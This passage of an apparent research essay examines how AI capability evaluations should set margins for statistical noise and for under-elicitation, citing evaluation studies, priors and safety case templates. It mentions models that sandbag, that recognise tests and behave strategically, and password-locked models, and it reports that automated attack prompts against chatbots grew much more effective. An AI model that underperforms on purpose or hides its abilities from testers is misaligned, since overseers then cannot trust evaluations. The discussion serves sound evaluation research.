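| 40 | 1.04 | 95% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | 1.65 | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 5.21 | 95% | 0.02% | 90% |

With 100 tasks, the noise allowance happens to equal the gap, so U averages 46% and is as likely to be below c as above it. With 1,000 tasks, U averages 40.5%. It would reach 46% only if luck raised the model's score by 5.5 points, which happens about once in 5,500 tests.

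The interval covers μ 95% of the time at every test length. But extra tasks bring both the score and the bound closer to μ, which is 8 points below c. To keep coverage of c at 90% or more, the gap g can be at most 0.36 standard errors, which is 2.8 points with 40 tasks but only 0.6 with 1,000. A longer test therefore needs better elicitation before anyone can apply the stated confidence to c.

The flat margin does better than U on long tests because its 10 points exceed the 8-point gap. If the gap were 12 points, coverage under the flat margin would also fall as the test got longer, from 40% with 40 tasks to 10% with 1,000. In this example the mistake does no harm, because 46% is still below the threshold. But U would be the same even if c were 60%.

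### Bias and unstable error bars

An interval can also miss the true score because its width is wrong. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated this fault from bias in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took 19 question-answering systems for which people had already judged all 1,000 answers, hid the judgments, and revealed only 250 per system. They used a pilot batch of those 250 to decide which kinds of answers the rest would come from. Since the full set of judgments gave each system's true score, they could count how often a 95% interval contained it.

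One way of combining the labels gave unbiased score estimates, but its intervals contained the true score only 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the system. The estimated variance was right on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the correct value because a few very large variance estimates offset many small ones. Most intervals were therefore too narrow. Using the correct variance with the same score estimates raised coverage to between 94% and 95%.

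A simpler method pooled all the labels, which introduced a bias because the pilot results affected their own weight. Its coverage was 75% to 91%. Using the correct variance raised coverage to between 87% and 95%. Coverage reached about 95% for every system only after the researchers also subtracted the bias.

The biases were at most 1.83 points. By the reasoning above, a shift of about 0.8 standard errors lowers the coverage of a two-sided 95% interval to 87%.

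Accounting for clusters corrects the width of a capability score's interval but doesn't move its centre. Liu and colleagues could correct the centre because they had the complete human judgments, but evaluators have no record of what a model would do under the best elicitation.

### Adding the two allowances

Suppose the developer with 100 tasks decides to allow 8 points for noise and 8 for under-elicitation. Adding them gives 16 points, which puts the bound at 54%, above the threshold. But many scientists would combine two errors in quadrature, by adding their squares and taking the square root:

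√(8² + 8²) = 11.3

This puts the bound at 49.3%, and the developer clears the model.

Quadrature is right for independent errors that average zero, because they often partly cancel. Noise averages zero, but the elicitation gap nearly always makes the score too low. If the gap is 8 points, lucky draws offset it and unlucky draws add to it, so the bound needs a margin of 16 points to cover c 95% of the time. The 11.3-point margin from quadrature covers c only 75% of the time.

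Averaging many scores reduces noise but does not correct for under-elicitation. If poor elicitation lowers each of 50 scores by 8 points, a regulator who averages them cancels out most of the noise, but the average is still 8 points too low.

Adding the full amounts can be too cautious, though. If 8 points is the largest plausible gap and most gaps are smaller, 16 points will usually be more than the developer needs. The right margin then depends on how likely each size of gap is.

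### What each kind of margin rewards

Under the flat margin, better elicitation can make a developer fail. Suppose the testers improve their prompts and the expected score rises from 38% to 43%. The developer would have passed with the old prompts but now fails, because the limit is 40%, even though the model is the same and c is still 46%.

With separate allowances, the testers can lower the elicitation allowance from 8 points to 3 because they have closed 5 points of the gap. On a 1,000-task test, the final bound is 48.5% with the old prompts and 48.6% with the new ones. Poor elicitation therefore no longer gives the developer an advantage, provided someone checks that the elicitation allowance is realistic.

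A purely statistical margin, by contrast, gives developers a reason to add tasks rather than improve elicitation. A developer who goes from 100 tasks to 1,000 raises the highest passing score from about 42% to about 47% without changing any prompts or tools. If writing the extra 900 tasks costs less than a month of elicitation work, the developer will probably write the tasks.

No fixed margin suits every model, either. Changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 36 points on CORE-Bench but barely changed it on METR's tasks. The margin needed also depends on how much elicitation the testers have already done. The METR agents that scored 5%, 30% and 38% were 33, 8 and 0 points below METR's best result.

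Some policies evaluate a model in two stages, with different levels of elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a policy that requires in-depth evaluations only if preliminary ones can't rule out a hazardous capability. The quoted passage mentions fine-tuning, prompt engineering and tools only for the in-depth stage. The elicitation gap is probably largest at the preliminary stage, and a model that passes there never gets the in-depth evaluation. If the developer uses one margin for both stages, it will be too small for the first or larger than necessary for the second.

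An auditor can also learn very little from an undivided margin. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system whose owner considers it acceptable to deploy because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the owner's limit of 0.25. The same paper warns that statistical arguments are sensitive to biased data and to the design of the metric. But the example has no error bar and doesn't indicate whether the 0.07 margin is meant to cover either problem.

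An auditor who knows the number of tasks and how they cluster can calculate how much of a 10-point margin covers noise. The rest reflects the developer's implicit assumption about g, which for the 100-task test is that g is at most 2 points. A developer who had to state this assumption would probably have to defend it. The EU code already calls for details of companies' margins, so the AI Office could request separate figures for noise and g.

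### The case for a single number

The simplest argument for one margin is that anyone can apply it. Staff don't need a statistician to subtract 10 from 50, and a developer who dislikes a result can't dispute the calculation. A flat margin also doesn't shrink to nearly nothing on a long test, as a confidence interval can.

A policy can keep these advantages by fixing the test conditions together with the margin. If it requires 1,000 unrelated tasks and a particular elicitation procedure, a 10-point margin consists of 2.5 points for noise and 7.5 for under-elicitation, and the policy can list both amounts. The person applying it still subtracts one number. If a developer later uses a shorter test or a weaker procedure, it is clear which part of the margin has to grow.

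One could reply that Bayesian statistics can handle both errors at once. The evaluator states a prior for g, combines it with the test result, and computes the probability that c is above the threshold. If that probability is low enough, the developer clears the model. This is a legitimate way to get one number, and it deals properly with gaps of different sizes.

But the test result provides no information about g, so if the evaluator's beliefs about μ and g are independent, the calculation uses the prior for g unchanged. The table gives the probability that c is above 50% after an observed score of 38%, for three invented normal priors for g, assuming every value of μ was equally plausible before the test.

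| Prior for g | 40 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 points (standard deviation 3) | 17% | 8% | 1% |
| About 8 points (standard deviation 6) | 34% | 30% | 26% |
| About 15 points (standard deviation 10) | 59% | 61% | 62% |

Under the middle prior, using 25 times as many tasks lowers the probability of being above the threshold only from 34% to 26%. On the longest test, that probability ranges from 1% to 62% depending on the prior. A developer who reported the 1% figure would therefore mostly be reporting an opinion about the elicitation gap.

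### Where a prior could come from

METR's experiment with GPT-4 suggests a gain of 8 points, give or take 8.5, but it tested only one old model on mostly harmless tasks. Published retests cover newer models but overrepresent large gains. Data on a developer's own past shortfalls most closely match its next evaluation, but few developers have enough of this data.

The remaining option is to ask experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how SaferAI does this for a related quantity, how much AI help raises an attacker's chance of success. SaferAI uses Delphi studies, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see each other's reasoning, along with language models that simulate experts. It then randomly samples a value from the estimates for each stage of an attack and multiplies these values, repeating this many thousands of times to get a distribution for overall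 success. A policy can set its trigger at a percentile of that distribution.

Evaluators could do the same for g by asking experts how many points they would expect to gain from better prompts, from better tools and from better fine-tuning. An auditor could then at least examine the spread of recorded answers. The paper says that experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that have never happened, so their estimates are hard to check. Estimates of g would be easier to check, because someone can retest a model a few months later and compare the gain with the forecast. Until experts have a track record of such forecasts, it is hard to tell whether their prior is better than a guess.

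Some evidence can also update the prior. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much it should change someone's mind when testers try to provoke harmful output and fail. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful response, that is strong evidence that the harm rate on such prompts is 0.5% rather than 1%, since the result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. But Kaur finds that such a result is almost worthless as evidence about whether any elicitation could make the model produce the output, however many prompts the testers use.

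A failed attempt at better elicitation is more informative. Let q₁ be the chance that an elicitation campaign succeeds if the model has the capability, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed if the model doesn't. In Kaur's method, a failure multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

Suppose the probability is 30%, as in the middle row of the table, and a new team tries for a month to bring the model above 50% and fails. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of nine and the probability drops to 4.5%, a far larger change than 900 extra tasks could produce. With q₁ = 0.2 and the same q₀, the probability falls only to 28%.

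So the evaluator needs a value for q₁, but the experiments on locked models can't provide one. Fine-tuning unlocked the ordinary models but mostly failed on the circuit-broken one, and nobody knows which of them a real model resembles. Repeating the campaign doesn't necessarily help, because the same team will tend to miss the same things. Kaur points out a similar limit. If a model recognises tests and adopts a single strategy for them, the total information from all the tests is capped by what that strategy reveals.

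### Correcting first and combining afterwards

Measurement laboratories also report a single combined uncertainty. Their standard reference is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), a companion to the guide on guard bands. Under the GUM, a laboratory first corrects its result for every significant systematic effect it knows of. The corrections are never exact, so the laboratory then combines each correction's remaining uncertainty with the noise, in quadrature if the errors are independent.

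For the 100-task test, suppose the evaluators believe that the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8 points. They correct the score upwards by the average, 4 points. A uniform distribution that is 8 points wide has a standard deviation of 8/√12, or 2.3 points, so the combined standard error is

√(4.9² + 2.3²) = 5.4 points

The margin is then 4 + 1.645 × 5.4, or 12.8 points, and the upper bound is 50.8%. This margin is between the 11.3 points from quadrature alone and the 16 from simple addition. Using quadrature alone, as in the earlier calculation, misapplies the rule because it treats the gap as an uncertainty without first correcting for it.

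The 95% is an average over evaluations, and it assumes their gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 8 points. For a model with a gap of 8, the bound covers c only 84% of the time. That may be acceptable to a regulator who deals with hundreds of models, but it is less acceptable when the few models with large gaps are also the most dangerous.

The GUM also depends on laboratories finding their systematic effects. If evaluators discover that crashes or refusals lowered a score, they can fix the fault and rerun the test. They worry about the part of g that comes from improvements nobody has found, and they have to use judgment to choose a distribution for it. The GUM allows this, but evaluators then face the problem of choosing a prior again.

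### Whether evaluations can bound capability from above

All these calculations give an upper bound on c once someone supplies a distribution or a maximum for g. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (December 2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations can't provide such a bound. They argue that this limitation is fundamental to tests based on observed behaviour, so more thorough testing can't remove it.

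Testers have no way to tell when elicitation is optimal. A model can also learn from what is in its prompt, so one that is partly competent at each component of an attack may learn what it lacks while it works. Testers can't easily predict whether it will.

But Barnett and Thiergart apply the argument differently to different risks. For misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can draw out of the model. If evaluators are better at this than attackers, they can in principle assess the risk. Unlike someone using a public chat window, they may have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. This advantage disappears if the weights leak, and it may never have existed against a state with its own specialists. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or under-elicit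 capabilities.

Because c is defined for a specified actor, a conditional upper bound is still possible. An evaluation team that spends a month fine-tuning a model has good grounds to claim that a lone attacker with $10,000 and no access to the weights won't do much better. The claim rests on a comparison of effort and access, so it doesn't have a 95% confidence level, and the comparison is no longer valid if the attacker gets new tools.

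The bound is much harder to defend when the worry is a model acting on its own, because the model might underperform on purpose or use abilities that its testers never found. Barnett and Thiergart note that fine-tuning can't bring out attacks that humans haven't thought of, since nobody has examples of them to train on.

Their strongest evidence was the CyberSecEval 2 retest of GPT-4 Turbo. They thought future systems might depend less on scaffolds and be easier to elicit, but considered this very uncertain. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex fits that prediction, but GPT-6 Astra's 36-point gain from a different harness, almost two years later, does not. Large gaps still occur in the newest models, though not on every test.

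The claim is right about confidence intervals, because no number of runs under one setup can bound the score a model would get under another. But it goes too far if it means that low scores are no evidence of safety. As the calculation with q₁ and q₀ shows, a model that fails after a strong, well-documented elicitation campaign is less likely to have the capability than one that fails a quick test.

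### Treating the errors separately

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, put the separation into the statistical model. Most AI evaluations, they say, implicitly use classical test theory, a century-old model from human testing in which a score is a true score plus random error. The error averages zero and has nothing to do with ability. Jo and Wilson think this is reasonable for people but wrong for AI models, whose scores shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding context. They add a term for each:

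score = true score + wording effect + settings effect + context effect + random error

Adding questions doesn't cancel these effects if the same people wrote them all in the same style. In a demonstration with seven open models and eight tasks, Jo and Wilson used several phrasings of each question and resampled questions together with their phrasings. Their estimates therefore reflect sensitivity to wording, which an ordinary interval from one phrasing per question can't measure.

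To identify the true score, however, they have to assume that wording effects average zero over all natural phrasings, which makes the true score the model's average over those phrasings. If ten phrasings average 38% and the best reliably gets 46%, their method would estimate 38%, but an attacker who found the best phrasing would score 46%. They also kept the settings fixed and didn't let the model reason or choose among several answers. Their method therefore gives a better estimate of μ for a broader setup, but it doesn't estimate c.

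They also propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state, among other things, which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed. An auditor could use the list of fixed sources to see what an interval leaves out. Gringras and Salahshoor similarly write that a capability claim reported without its elicitation is a claim about a test configuration.

Evaluators can quantify some systematic errors. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that scores chatbots by the percentage of their responses that are unsafe. Software grades most of the responses, and its mistakes are the largest source of error the developers have observed. The developers compute upper and lower bounds for each score from how often the software passes an unsafe response and how often it flags a safe one. They designed it to avoid passing unsafe responses, so it more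 often errs by flagging safe ones, and a chatbot is probably safer than its score suggests.

A simple example shows how such rates can correct a score. Suppose a grader flags 6% of a chatbot's responses, and it is known to flag 4% of safe responses and to miss 10% of unsafe ones. If p is the true share of unsafe responses, then

0.06 = 0.9p + 0.04(1 − p)

and p is 2.3%. Grading a million more responses with the same software would give a very precise 6%.

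This works because people can read a sample of the responses and decide which are unsafe. The nearest equivalent for elicitation is a password-locked model, but we have no password that reveals an ordinary model's full capability.

The bounds in AILuminate also don't cover under-elicitation. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted the attack to a particular chatbot would get a substantially higher share of unsafe responses. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval used software to improve its attack prompts step by step. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, and a gap of 70 points would be much larger than the grader's errors.

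*Safety case template for frontier AI* separates the problems without putting numbers on them. A developer who follows it makes one claim about the test result and another that there was no under-elicitation, and must support each with its own evidence. An independent review of the evaluation could support the claim about the result. Evidence against under-elicitation could include a report on what the testers tried, transcripts that outsiders can read, and proof that the testers fine-tuned the model. The testers should keep improving their prompts and scaffolds on separate development tasks until the gains diminish and they see no more accidental failures.

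The template also lists ways in which each claim could be false. People who discover a better technique may keep it secret. A state may have private data to fine-tune on, such as an unpublished collection of software vulnerabilities. For both problems, the template suggests a sufficiently conservative threshold, which is in effect a margin. This still improves on an undivided margin, because the developer has to state which weaknesses the lower threshold is meant to cover. But the template doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be.

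The template treats its claims as either true or false, but suggests giving them probabilities in future. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of the test result and 70% sure that there was no serious under-elicitation. If the two judgments are independent, the developer can be about 67% sure of both. Adding tasks until the first figure reaches 99% raises this combined confidence to 69%. Improving elicitation until the second figure reaches 90%, with the first still at 95%, raises it to 86%.
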